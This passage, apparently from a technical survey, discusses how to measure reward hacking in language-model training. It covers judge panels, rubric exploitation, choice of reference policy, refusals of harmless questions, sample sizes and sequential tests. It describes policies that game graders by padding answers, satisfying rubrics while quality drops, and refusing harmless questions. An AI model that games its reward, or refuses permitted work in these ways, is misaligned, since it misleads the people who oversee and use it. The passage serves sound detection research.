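The hacking rate includes failures that were already present before training. If the supervised model refused a harmless question and the trained policy refuses it in the same words, the hacking rate still counts a failure. The newly rewarded failure rate covers only the questions on which the trained policy got a higher reward than the supervised model, and gives the share of those on which the judge finds a failure. It excludes the repeated refusal because identical answers get identical rewards.

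The newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the hacking rate under both rewards, at both 2 billion and 32 billion parameters. By Bayes' rule, the reward therefore rose more often on failed answers than on good ones. The team concludes that training creates failures, which is a stronger claim than the measure supports.

The rewards subtract 0.01 for every word. If the supervised model refuses a harmless question in 40 words and the trained policy refuses it in 10, the reward rises by 0.3 and the refusal counts as a newly rewarded failure, even though the supervised model had already refused. To isolate new failures, the judge would also have to label the supervised model's answer, so that the measure could exclude questions where that answer had already failed. Another option is to calculate the worse rate only for questions on which the reward rose, which would give the share of reward gains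 that came with a worse answer.

The other measures give a clearer result. On questions with a clear right choice between answering and refusing, the smallest and largest models scored as follows:

| Model and reward | Hacking rate | Reward–oracle gap |
|---|---|---|
| **2 billion, outcome-only** | 42.6% | −0.98 |
| **32 billion, outcome-only** | 18.3% | −0.64 |
| **2 billion, answer-aware** | 25.5% | +0.21 |
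| **32 billion, answer-aware** | 11.9% | +0.22 |

With the outcome-only reward, the judge scored the 2-billion-parameter policy almost a point below its reference while the reward rose. The judge rated the larger policy worse than its reference less often, but still in 54.9 per cent of comparisons, so its win rate was at most about 45 per cent.

With the answer-aware reward, the average gap was positive for both model sizes, so neither policy was reward hacking in the narrow sense. But 40 per cent of the smaller model's answers and 26.4 per cent of the larger model's were worse than the reference's. This is better evidence than Abahana's that answers to individual prompts can get worse even when the average gap is positive, although some of these losses are probably noise from comparing one answer with another.

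The judge's instructions identified which answer came from the baseline and which from the trained model, and always listed the baseline first. Either the labels or the order could shift the scores, so a gap of +0.2 on a ten-point scale is too small to establish an improvement. The drop of almost a point is harder to attribute to labelling, but a blind test with the order reversed would have settled the question with little extra work.

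### An indirect comparison from 2025

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, used GPT-4 as judge and showed it each pair of answers in both orders. They had developed a variant of PPO that penalises a particular change in the activity of the model's last layer, and they compared it with both the supervised model and ordinary PPO. Since both faced the same opponent, their results also allow a rough comparison of ordinary PPO with its own starting point. The win rates below count ties as half:

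| Test set | New method against the supervised model | New method against ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpful dialogue** | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| **Harmless dialogue** | 79% | 84% |
| **General instructions** | 74% | 78% |
| **Summaries** | 86% | 76.5% |

On the first three test sets, ordinary PPO did slightly worse than the supervised model against the common opponent, which suggests that PPO training made the model worse. On summaries it did better. The differences on the first three sets are only three to five points, and comparing each model with a common opponent is a poor substitute for comparing the two directly, so these results are a reason to test for reward hacking but don't show that it occurred.

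Miao and colleagues also had GPT-4 identify individual hacked answers. If GPT-4 rates some style of answer too low, that error affects both the hacking labels and the win rates, so agreement between them would not reveal it. They also checked the win rates with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human evaluators.

### If the stronger judge is also wrong

One objection to all these studies is that a stronger judge's scores are still not ground truth. If a weaker judge gives a policy 70 and a stronger one gives it 30, the stronger judge may just be stricter.

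In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) accept this and decline to interpret the size of the gap. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini to score answers against a rubric. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. They did not use the stronger judge for the training reward because it cost about 20 times as much.

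In the medical run with the largest model, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 per cent over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72 per cent. In the scientific run, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46 per cent.

Yang and colleagues rely on the opposite directions. Suppose the stronger judge's score at step t is G(t) = Q(t) + b, where Q is true quality and b is a fixed bias. Then

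G(t₂) − G(t₁) = Q(t₂) − Q(t₁).

The judge's bias cancels out, so a falling score means falling quality no matter how strict the judge is. But a strict judge can create a gap without any reward hacking, which is a reason not to use the gap rule with a model judge.

The argument fails if the bias changes along with the policy, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. This can happen even if the judge's preferences stay the same. A judge that always marks down bullet points will penalise a policy more and more as the policy learns to use them, and the policy's score can fall while people like the answers as much as before. The size of the fall then matters, even if the gap can be ignored. Bias could explain the whole scientific result only if the judge had become more than 20 points too harsh on the policy's answers, but three points would be enough to explain the medical result.

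The decline in the scientific domain appears to be real, because late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Every one of these answers also reached the length limit, which may account for part of the decline, as in the legal-question experiment. In both domains, Yang and colleagues measure the decline from the peak. This shows over-optimisation, but not whether the policy became worse than the model it started from.

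### Panels of judges

A panel of models from different companies should be less affected by the biases of any one model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check policies trained against a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). All of them applied the same rubrics.

The exploitation rate is the share of criteria newly credited by the training grader since the checkpoint 25 steps earlier that all three panel members reject, weighted by the criteria's value in the rubric. With the weak grader, the rate rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

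Part of the rise may come from how it is measured. A weak grader sometimes credits a criterion by mistake at one checkpoint but not at another. Early in training, most newly credited criteria reflect real improvements rather than these random mistakes. Once the policy stops improving, mistakes make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria, even if the policy exploits the grader no more than before.

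Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the judges against medical and scientific experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field on whether an answer met a criterion. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail" verdicts, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini, the weak training grader** | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader** | 80.2 | 80.1 |
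| **Individual panel members** | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| **Unanimous panel** | 80.5 | 80.3 |

Even when its verdicts had to be unanimous, the panel was no closer to the experts than its individual members were. If the three models erred independently, combining them should have helped. In a separate test, each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 per cent of criteria. Two judges who were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently would agree on only 68 per cent. The panel members may therefore share most of their errors. Alternatively, many of the disputed verdicts may be cases where experts disagree, since the panel's scores are within the range of agreement that other benchmarks report between human graders.

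The table also shows that such scores are a poor guide to a judge's behaviour under optimisation. GPT-4o-mini scored only four to six points below the panel, yet by the end of training most of the new credit it gave was for criteria that the whole panel rejected. The expert test used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained to score well with these graders. The panel's scores have the same limitation, because the experts did not grade the trained policy's answers.

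### The same judges with and without a rubric

What the judges are asked to do can matter more than which models they are. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong grader and compared it with the model it started from. The panel made the comparison once with the rubric and once without it, rating overall quality in the second case. After the exclusion of ties, 432 prompts remained:

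| | Without the rubric, starting model preferred | Without the rubric, trained policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| **With the rubric, starting model preferred** | 51 | 8 |
| **With the rubric, trained policy preferred** | 304 | 69 |

With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 373 prompts (86 per cent). Without it, the same three models preferred the starting model on 355 prompts (82 per cent). A policy can therefore win a large majority of judged comparisons by satisfying the rubric, even when the same judges rate its answers as worse overall.

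The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight is for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent is for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The answers nearly tripled in length during training. Judging without the rubric, the panel gave the trained policy 1.07 points more for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 less for factual correctness and 2.91 less for conciseness.

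Whether the medical policy trained with the weak grader counts as reward hacking also depends on the judges' instructions. When the panel applied the rubric, the policy's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.36, still better than its reference. When the panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it rated the policy more than two points below the reference. The sign rule would flag the policy only when the panel judged without the rubric.

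The rubric-free verdict can't be treated as the truth either. The judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible for medical questions, but it favours the starting model's shorter answers. The conflict was much smaller on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, where the panel preferred the trained policy in 68 per cent of comparisons with the rubric and 43 per cent without it.

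Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write as though it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. The signal could help a team decide when to run a more expensive check, but it can't detect a flawed rubric, because its standard of quality is answers that follow the rubric.

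Doctors could settle the conflict between the two sets of verdicts with a fairly small sample. They could compare the two models' answers on 100 of the 304 prompts where the verdicts conflict, without knowing which model wrote which. If they preferred the starting model on 70, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that preference rate would be about 61 to 79 per cent, which would support the rubric-free judges on those prompts.

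## When the reference policy is too weak, too strong or already flawed

A policy's human win rate depends as much on the reference policy as on the policy itself. If the reference policy is unsuitable, the sign rule can pass a policy that has become much worse or flag one that has improved, even if every human judgement is sound.

### A weak reference hides a decline

Suppose people compare checkpoints from one training run with the supervised model. The best checkpoint wins 68 per cent of comparisons and the final one wins 56 per cent, while the learned reward rises throughout. The sign rule does not flag the final checkpoint because it still beats the reference. With 400 judgements, the confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 51 to 61 per cent, so it would also pass a release test that requires the whole interval to lie above 50 per cent.

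The Bradley–Terry formula gives an estimate of how the final checkpoint would do against the best one. The log-odds of each win rate is that checkpoint's lead over the reference:

log(0.68 / 0.32) ≈ 0.75 and log(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24.

The final checkpoint trails the best by about 0.51 points, so

P(final preferred to best) = σ(−0.51) ≈ 0.37.

If people made this comparison directly and the final checkpoint won 37 per cent of 400 judgements, the sign rule would flag it even with a five-point tolerance.

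Win rates become less informative as the reference gets weaker, because few judgements can distinguish two policies that both beat it on nearly every prompt. If the win rate falls from 95 to 90 per cent, the same calculation implies that the later policy would win only 32 per cent of comparisons with the earlier one, even though the drop looks milder than one from 68 to 56.

Such a threshold can be low. In one simulator used by Laidlaw and colleagues, where the task is to manage pandemic restrictions, the base policy earned a true reward of −12.26, while a policy trained directly on the true reward earned −2.65. A policy that reached −5 and then fell back to −12 would have lost almost all of its gain without counting as reward hacking, because it would still have scored above the base policy.

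The same problem affects the method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use to repair a hand-written reward. They prove, under strong assumptions, that once the policy stops changing, it is no worse than the reference. They also give a small example in which the method stops too early. The policy moves to an option that people prefer to the reference's choice. The reward already ranks that option above the reference's choice, so the method makes no further corrections, even though a better option exists.

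They found that their method worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy. A reference used for repair only has to provide behaviour that exposes the reward's mistakes. A randomly initialised model would be useless as the threshold in a detector for language models, because it writes gibberish and almost any trained policy would beat it.

### A strong opponent raises false alarms

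Now suppose the opponent is a much larger model or a skilled human writer. The policy wins 20 per cent of comparisons before training and 35 per cent afterwards. Its learned reward has risen but people still prefer the opponent, so the sign rule flags it. Yet the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the trained policy would beat the policy it started from in about 68 per cent of comparisons.

As with the human-written summaries in the summarisation project, the threshold should be the starting policy's win rate against the same opponent. A team can therefore test the change:

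change in win rate = w(trained policy) − w(starting policy).

Here the change is +15 points. With 400 separate judgements for each policy, its interval runs from about 9 to 21 points, so there is no sign of a decline. The corrected rule flags a policy only if its learned reward has risen and the whole interval for the change lies below zero.

The correction takes many judgements when the opponent is much stronger than the starting policy. Suppose training has made the policy slightly worse, so that it would win 45 per cent of direct comparisons with the starting policy. A team would need about 780 direct judgements for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. The same decline lowers the win rate by only three percentage points against an opponent that the starting policy beats 20 per cent of the time, so detecting it takes about 5,200 judgements across the two policies. The team can reuse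 the starting policy's half of these for later checkpoints, and judging both policies on the same prompts may reduce the number further.

### Evidence from public benchmarks

Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval require a similar choice, because they use a model judge to compare every model with one fixed baseline. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the baseline matters. Five model judges compared every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, making about 866,000 comparisons in total. The study then used each model in turn as the only baseline and checked whether the resulting ranking matched the one from all pairs.

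The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, had a rank correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking. For o3, the strongest model, the correlation was 0.818. If there were no ties, the ranking based on Gemma had 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order, and the one based on o3 had 21.

o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts can't show which of the others is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if their results against the baseline differ. On average, 45 per cent of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline, compared with 61 per cent with o3 Mini, the best baseline on this measure. They estimate that detecting a 55-to-45 split between two models takes 617 informative prompts, which means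 nearly 1,400 prompts with o3 as the baseline.

A middling opponent is therefore a good choice for ranking many models. But a team checking for reward hacking usually has a narrower question, and for such cases Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing the model directly with the natural baseline and drawing no conclusions about other pairs. If the team wants to know whether training made the model worse, that baseline is the starting policy. Finding out whether the model has become worse since halfway through training would take a separate comparison with the checkpoint from that point.

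They also recommend comparing all pairs when there are no more than three models. A team could do this with the starting policy, the best checkpoint and the latest one. This takes three judgements per prompt, the same number as comparing each model with an outside one.

### A reference that shares the fault

A reference may already exploit the reward model. Suppose the reference is a supervised model trained on answers from an older assistant, which had learned from a similar reward model to end every reply with a list of generic tips. The new policy keeps the habit. People see the tips in both answers, so the tips have little effect on which one they choose, and the reward model adds about the same amount to both scores. Neither the win rate nor the reward gain reveals the fault. The newly rewarded failure rate can also miss it, because it leaves out questions on which the reward did not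 rise.

Under the Laidlaw definition, a policy that inherits a fault from its reference is not reward hacking, since it is no worse than the reference. The definition also requires the learned reward to correlate with true quality on the reference's answers. Checking this correlation may reveal the fault, but only if some answers have it and others don't. If half the reference's answers contain the tips, and those answers score higher but are worse, the correlation falls. If every answer contains them, the scores all shift by about the same amount and the correlation stays the same.

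A second reference with a different origin, such as human-written answers or a model from before any training against a reward model, can reveal a flaw in the first. Because the second reference may be much stronger or weaker than the policy, the team should look at the change in win rate and read a sample of the losing answers.

Updating the reference can gradually introduce a fault that the policy and reference share. Suppose a team replaces the reference with the latest checkpoint after each round, and each new policy wins 48 per cent of comparisons with the one before. With 400 judgements, 48 per cent is well within the range expected by chance if the two policies were equally good, so no round triggers a warning. After ten rounds, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the policy would win only 31 per cent of comparisons with the original. Keeping the original as a permanent second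 reference prevents this decline from going unnoticed.

There is also little evidence that a moving reference helps training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried it with two baseline methods that penalise the policy for moving away from a reference. Resetting that reference to the previous round's policy brought no substantial improvement.

### A reference with a different style

Supervised models often imitate short answers written by contractors, while policies trained with reinforcement learning tend to write longer answers with more formatting. People comparing the two can end up judging length or layout instead of content. The reinforcement-learning policy may then win with worse content if people like the longer format, or lose with better content if they dislike it.

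Figures from Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest how large this effect can be. They compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 20 models with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The rank correlation was 81.4 per cent before adjusting for answer length and 95 per cent afterwards. Comparing all pairs of models instead of using a fixed baseline, without the length adjustment, raised it only to 85.4 per cent. However, this Chatbot Arena ranking was itself adjusted for style, which probably favoured the length-adjusted results.

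Some benchmarks control for more than length. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes a style-controlled win rate, which also balances features such as formatting and variety of wording.

The simplest remedy is to keep only pairs with similar lengths, but this can discard most of the data. If only 60 of 400 pairs differ in length by less than a tenth, the interval widens from about ±5 points to ±13. Those 60 prompts are the ones on which the policy did not pad its answer, so they are not a fair sample. Alternatively, a team can draw several answers from the reference policy and use the one closest in length to the policy's. This keeps more prompts but no longer tests the reference's usual behaviour.

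Adjusting win rates for length can also hide the fault that the team is looking for. Suppose a policy's only fault is padding, and its win rate against the reference is 42 per cent before adjustment and 50 per cent after. Users would find the policy worse than the reference, but the adjusted figure makes the two look equal. The team should base the flag on the unadjusted win rate and use the adjusted one to help find the cause.

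### Do win rates carry over to another opponent?

The 37 per cent estimate assumes that the two checkpoints' win rates against the supervised model determine how the checkpoints would do against each other. This requires preferences to be transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus the log-odds of preferring B to C.

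Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions with model judges. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on about 4 per cent of prompts when the three models being compared were far apart in quality, and on 8.5 per cent when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was non-transitive on 21 to 23 per cent of prompts in all cases, and the order of the answers affected its choices on more than 96 per cent. Checkpoints from one run are usually close in quality, the condition in which GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent.

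Averaging over prompts removed most of the inconsistency. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no three models whose overall win rates formed a cycle. But the win rates did not exactly fit the formula. GPT-4-Turbo, as a contestant, won 50 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68 per cent of comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. The formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 per cent.

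Only 20 per cent of the models kept the same rank whichever of the 20 models served as the baseline. This is a demanding test, since a tiny change can make two nearly equal models swap places. By contrast, in *LaoBench* (2025), which evaluates models in the Lao language, changing the baseline to Claude Opus 4.1 shifted the win rates but left the rankings largely stable.

The final checkpoint in the earlier example would still clearly lose if a four-point error raised its predicted win rate to 41 per cent. Sampling error would not turn the loss into a win either, because with 400 judgements behind each of the two original win rates, the interval for the prediction runs from about 31 to 44 per cent.

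Uneven performance across prompts could make a larger difference, even with perfectly transitive preferences. Suppose the best checkpoint wins 68 per cent of comparisons with the reference on every kind of prompt, while the final checkpoint wins 95 per cent on half the prompts and 17 per cent on the other half, an average of 56 per cent. Applying the formula to each half separately gives the final checkpoint a win rate against the best one of 90 per cent on the first half and 9 per cent on the second, or 49 per cent overall. The estimate of 37 per cent is therefore a good reason to compare the two checkpoints directly, but it can't replace that comparison.

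Changing the judge's instructions does not reliably make its preferences transitive. Xu and colleagues found that a checklist helped slightly, while allowing ties or asking the judge to reason first made non-transitive preferences more common. *ELSPR* (2025) calls the improvement from such prompts limited and proposes cleaning the data used to train judges. These results all concern model judges. Xu and colleagues say human biases may also make people's preferences non-transitive, but they did not test this.

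### Comparing with the best checkpoint so far

Comparing each checkpoint with the best earlier one, as well as with the reference, directly addresses the problem of a weak reference. The table shows how much labelling this requires for a run with ten checkpoints and 400 judgements per comparison.

| Plan | Judgements |
|---|---|
| **Each checkpoint against the starting policy** | 4,000 |
| **The same, plus each later checkpoint against the best so far** | 7,600 |
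| **Each checkpoint and the starting policy against two outside references, plus the first plan** | 12,800 |
| **All pairs, including the starting policy** | 22,000 |

Xu and colleagues propose a tournament that needs fewer comparisons than testing all pairs. It matches each new model with opponents close to its estimated strength, much like a binary search. Adding an eleventh model would take four comparisons instead of ten, and the method agreed with human rankings almost as well as comparing all pairs did.

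Choosing the best checkpoint introduces selection bias. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 60 per cent against the starting policy. With 400 judgements each, the highest measured rate will average nearly 64 per cent by luck. An eleventh checkpoint of the same quality will therefore appear, on average, almost four points worse. If a team tests that difference as though it had picked the earlier checkpoint in advance, the chance of falsely flagging a decline is about 14 per cent instead of the intended 2.5 per cent.

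The team can remove this bias by using the old judgements to choose the opponent, then comparing the two checkpoints directly on new prompts. New judgements of the saved answers would not be enough, because the chosen checkpoint may by chance have written unusually good answers to the old prompts.

The checkpoint with the highest score may not be the best one. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates the smallest difference in win rate that common benchmarks can detect with one model judge. It is 10.1 points for Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and 9.8 for AlpacaEval's 805. Adding a second judge lowers these figures to 7.5 and 7.1, which helps much more than the extra 305 prompts do. By the one-judge standard, 37 of 53 published improvements were too small to detect. The estimates come from the paper's own prompts and judges, so they are only a rough guide elsewhere, but a lead of three or four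 points clearly doesn't prove that a checkpoint is the best.

Using several references also makes the result depend less on any one of them. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues added randomly chosen baselines one at a time, the ranking came closer to the full ranking and varied less. But the gain was smaller than the difference between using an average baseline and using the strongest model as the baseline, so avoiding a bad reference matters more than adding references. A team that raises a flag whenever any one of several references wins also needs a stricter test for each.

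### Worse than the peak but better than the reference

The sign rule does not flag the final checkpoint in the 68-to-56 example. Whether this is an error depends on what the flag is supposed to mean. Under the Laidlaw definition, the rule is right, because the policy is still better than its reference.

The definition of Skalse and colleagues gives a different answer because it compares every pair of policies in a set. If the set contains only the starting policy and the final checkpoint, the policy with the higher learned reward is also the better one, so there is no reversal. Adding the best checkpoint creates a reversal, because the final checkpoint has a higher learned reward than the best checkpoint but is worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that their repaired reward avoids reward hacking under both definitions, but for Skalse's they consider only the trained policy and its reference.

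The bound that Laidlaw and colleagues prove depends on the base policy in the same way. A policy that passes under this bound may still be far worse than another checkpoint. The bound also requires the base policy to give some probability to everything the trained policy does. A team can't use a set of human-written answers as the base, because there are no probabilities for calculating the divergence.

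However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the base policy as the threshold because it is the designer's fallback. Once a team has saved a better checkpoint, that is a fallback too, so the same reasoning supports comparing the final policy with the best checkpoint. Releasing the final policy in the example would therefore be a mistake, even though the example is not reward hacking in the narrow sense.

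The choice of reference policy matters less when the damage is severe. In the language-model experiment, which used a larger reward model's score as the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37 and the policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. Only a reference more than seven points worse than the base policy would have hidden that decline. For smaller declines, a team should report flags against the starting policy separately from those against the best checkpoint, because only a flag against the starting policy means the team would have done better not to train at all.

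## When human judgements are too few or drawn from the wrong prompts

Even with a suitable reference policy, a team can only estimate the human win rate from a sample of judgements. If the sample is small, the team can fail to detect that the policy has become worse. A sample drawn from the wrong prompts is harder to notice, because collecting more judgements on the same kind of prompts only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong win rate.

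### How many judgements the flag needs

Suppose a team wants to show that the true win rate is below 50 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of flagging a policy exactly as good as its reference. It also wants an 80 per cent chance (the test's power) of flagging a policy whose true win rate is p. With one judgement per prompt and no ties, it needs about

n = [ ( 1.645 · 0.5 + 0.842 · √(p(1 − p)) ) / (0.5 − p) ]²

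judgements. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5 per cent and 0.842 with probability 20 per cent. The sign rule with a 95 per cent interval allows only 2.5 per cent of false flags, so 1.96 replaces 1.645.

| True win rate | Judgements, 5% false flags | Judgements, 2.5% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 150 | 190 |
| **45%** | 620 | 780 |
| **48%** | 3,860 | 4,900 |

Halving the win rate's distance from 50 per cent roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed to detect the difference. The 60 prompts per comparison in the *ODIN* study would give 80 per cent power only if the true win rate were about 34 per cent or lower. A sample of that size can confirm a large drop in human preference but will usually miss a moderate one.

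### A missing flag does not clear the policy

If a policy's true win rate against its reference is 45 per cent and the team collects 150 judgements, the test flags the policy only about a third of the time. The other two-thirds of such samples show "no significant decline", although the policy is worse than its reference. A team could therefore avoid flags by collecting fewer judgements.

A non-inferiority test presumes that the policy is unacceptably worse than the reference unless the judgements show otherwise. Before seeing any judgements, the team chooses the largest loss it would tolerate, say five points. The test then presumes that the true win rate is 45 per cent or lower, and the policy passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above 45 per cent. This is the one-sided version of an equivalence test, which also requires the upper end to be below 55 per cent. A team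 looking for reward hacking doesn't need the upper limit, because it has no reason to reject a policy for having a high win rate.

With a five-point margin and a test at the 5 per cent level, a policy exactly as good as its reference needs about 610 judgements for an 80 per cent chance of passing. A policy with a true win rate of 55 per cent needs only about 150. If the margin is two points, the equally good policy needs about 3,860. In the earlier 400-prompt example, a policy with 200 wins would pass with a five-point margin, while the stricter release test requires 220.

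With a large sample, a policy can be both flagged and cleared. If a policy wins 48 per cent of 4,000 judgements, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 46.5 to 49.5 per cent. The whole interval is below 50 per cent, so the policy is flagged as worse than its reference, but it is also cleared because the shortfall is smaller than the margin. The team should report both results, because reporting only the flag would exaggerate the problem.

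### Why 900 votes can be worth 450

These sample sizes assume independent judgements. Votes on the same pair of answers are not independent, because if one person sees that an answer ignores the question, the next person probably will too. Suppose m people judge each pair, and the votes of any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the average over V votes is then

(σ² / V) · [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ],

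where σ² is the variance of one vote. The factor in brackets is the design effect. With three raters per pair and a correlation of 0.5, it equals 2, so 900 votes on 300 pairs are worth only 450 independent ones. Adding more raters has a limit. However many people judge those 300 pairs, the votes can never be worth more than 300/ρ, or 600.

The correlation between raters' judgements of the same item varies by task. *ODIN* and other preference studies seldom report it in this form, but *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models draw, gives an example from another field. In an existing collection of 11,075 drawings, two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing had a correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, 900 votes from three raters per item would carry about as much information as 510 independent votes.

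For a fixed number of votes, the variance is smallest when each prompt gets one vote (m = 1), so a team should add prompts before adding raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found empirically that rating each document once ranked systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical distributions to human ratings, mostly of how offensive or toxic a text was. They then simulated a pool of raters, a model that matched the raters' distribution, and a slightly distorted model. For many common metrics, five to ten ratings per item were too few to tell the two models apart reliably. Even with 1,000 items, a comparison based on mean absolute error needed at least 25 raters per item.

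The advice depends on the metric. Mean absolute error measures how far a model's average rating on each item is from the human average, so any noise in those averages changes the result. A win count records only which model came closer, so small changes in the averages often don't change the winner. For win counts, Homan and colleagues found that more items with fewer ratings worked better. They count a win when a model is closer to the human ratings, not when a person prefers it. But the human win rate also averages one result per prompt, so their finding supports spreading votes over many prompts, although it comes from simulations whose distributions the team chose partly by eye.

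An exception is when prompts are expensive, for example because an expert has to write each one. If a prompt costs c times as much as a vote, the best number of raters per prompt is about √( c(1 − ρ)/ρ ). At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, two raters per prompt are better than one if a prompt costs more than twice as much as a vote. A team that uses one rater per prompt still needs a second person to judge a subset of the prompts in order to estimate ρ.

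### The same rater on many prompts

Votes from one person on different prompts are also correlated. A rater who dislikes long answers will vote against a wordy policy on many prompts. The design effect applies here too, with m as the number of votes per rater, and even a tiny correlation matters when m is large. Suppose three people each judge 300 different pairs, with a correlation of 0.02 between one person's votes. The design effect is nearly 7, so the 900 votes are worth about 130 independent ones. If 90 people each judged 10 pairs, the 900 votes would be worth about 760.

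Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by resampling real ratings. One of their datasets contains social media comments in batches of 20, with the same people rating the whole batch. Finding a significant difference in accuracy between a model and a distorted copy took 500 ratings when the resampling ignored this structure and 2,500 when it kept the batches together. The team tested only a few budgets, and none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be from about twofold to tenfold. An analysis that ignores who cast each vote will report p-values that are too small.

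To avoid this error, a team needs to store an identifier for each rater and resample both raters and prompts when it computes the interval. It should also cap the number of votes per rater.

### Checking again and again

A team that tests ten equally good checkpoints at the 5 per cent level, with independent judgements for each, has a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

of raising at least one false flag. Testing each checkpoint at the 0.5 per cent level keeps the total below 5 per cent. However, the number of judgements needed to detect a true win rate of 45 per cent then rises from about 620 to about 1,170 per checkpoint.

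The same problem can arise with a single checkpoint. Suppose the team tests after every 100 judgements and stops at the first significant result. After ten tests, the chance of falsely flagging the checkpoint is about 17 per cent. That is lower than the 40 per cent for ten independent tests, because these tests share data, but it is still more than three times the intended 5 per cent. Ordinary tests generally no longer guarantee the intended error rate when the decision to stop depends on the results, as *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) explains.

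A sequential test limits the chance of a false flag however often the team checks the results. A simple one works like a bet against the policy. The team starts with a stake W of 1 and chooses a fraction b. After each judgement, it multiplies W by 1 + b if the policy lost and by 1 − b if it won, and leaves W unchanged after a tie. If the true win rate is 50 per cent or higher, W does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The team can therefore check after every judgement and flag the policy as soon as W reaches 20.

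The fraction b determines which declines the test can detect. With b at 0.1 and a true win rate of 45 per cent, the sequential test raises the flag after about 600 judgements on average, and within roughly 850 in four samples out of five. A test with a fixed sample size needs 620 judgements for the same 80 per cent power. If the true win rate is 40 per cent, the sequential test needs only about 200 on average. But if it is between 47.5 and 50 per cent, W tends to shrink even though the policy is slightly worse than the reference, so detecting such small declines requires a smaller b.

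Restarting W at 1 for each checkpoint prevents good early checkpoints from delaying the detection of a later decline. If W carried over instead, 400 judgements of a policy with a 60 per cent win rate would typically bring it below one ten-thousandth, and a later decline would take a very long time to raise it back to 1. If W restarts for each of ten checkpoints, the threshold should be 200 instead of 20.

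### A certified hacker that failed replication

When power is low, even a valid test exaggerates the declines it detects, an effect known as the winner's curse. With 150 judgements, a decline is flagged at the 5 per cent level only if the observed win rate is about 43 per cent or lower. If the true rate is 48 per cent, a loss of two points, every flagged sample overstates that loss at least threefold.

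*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training a small language model to play Wordle, a game in which players guess a hidden word. A green tile marks a letter in the right position, and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word. The proxy reward gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones, while the true score was higher for faster solutions. The author certified a policy as reward hacking only if its proxy score was higher and its true score lower than those of the model that training started from.

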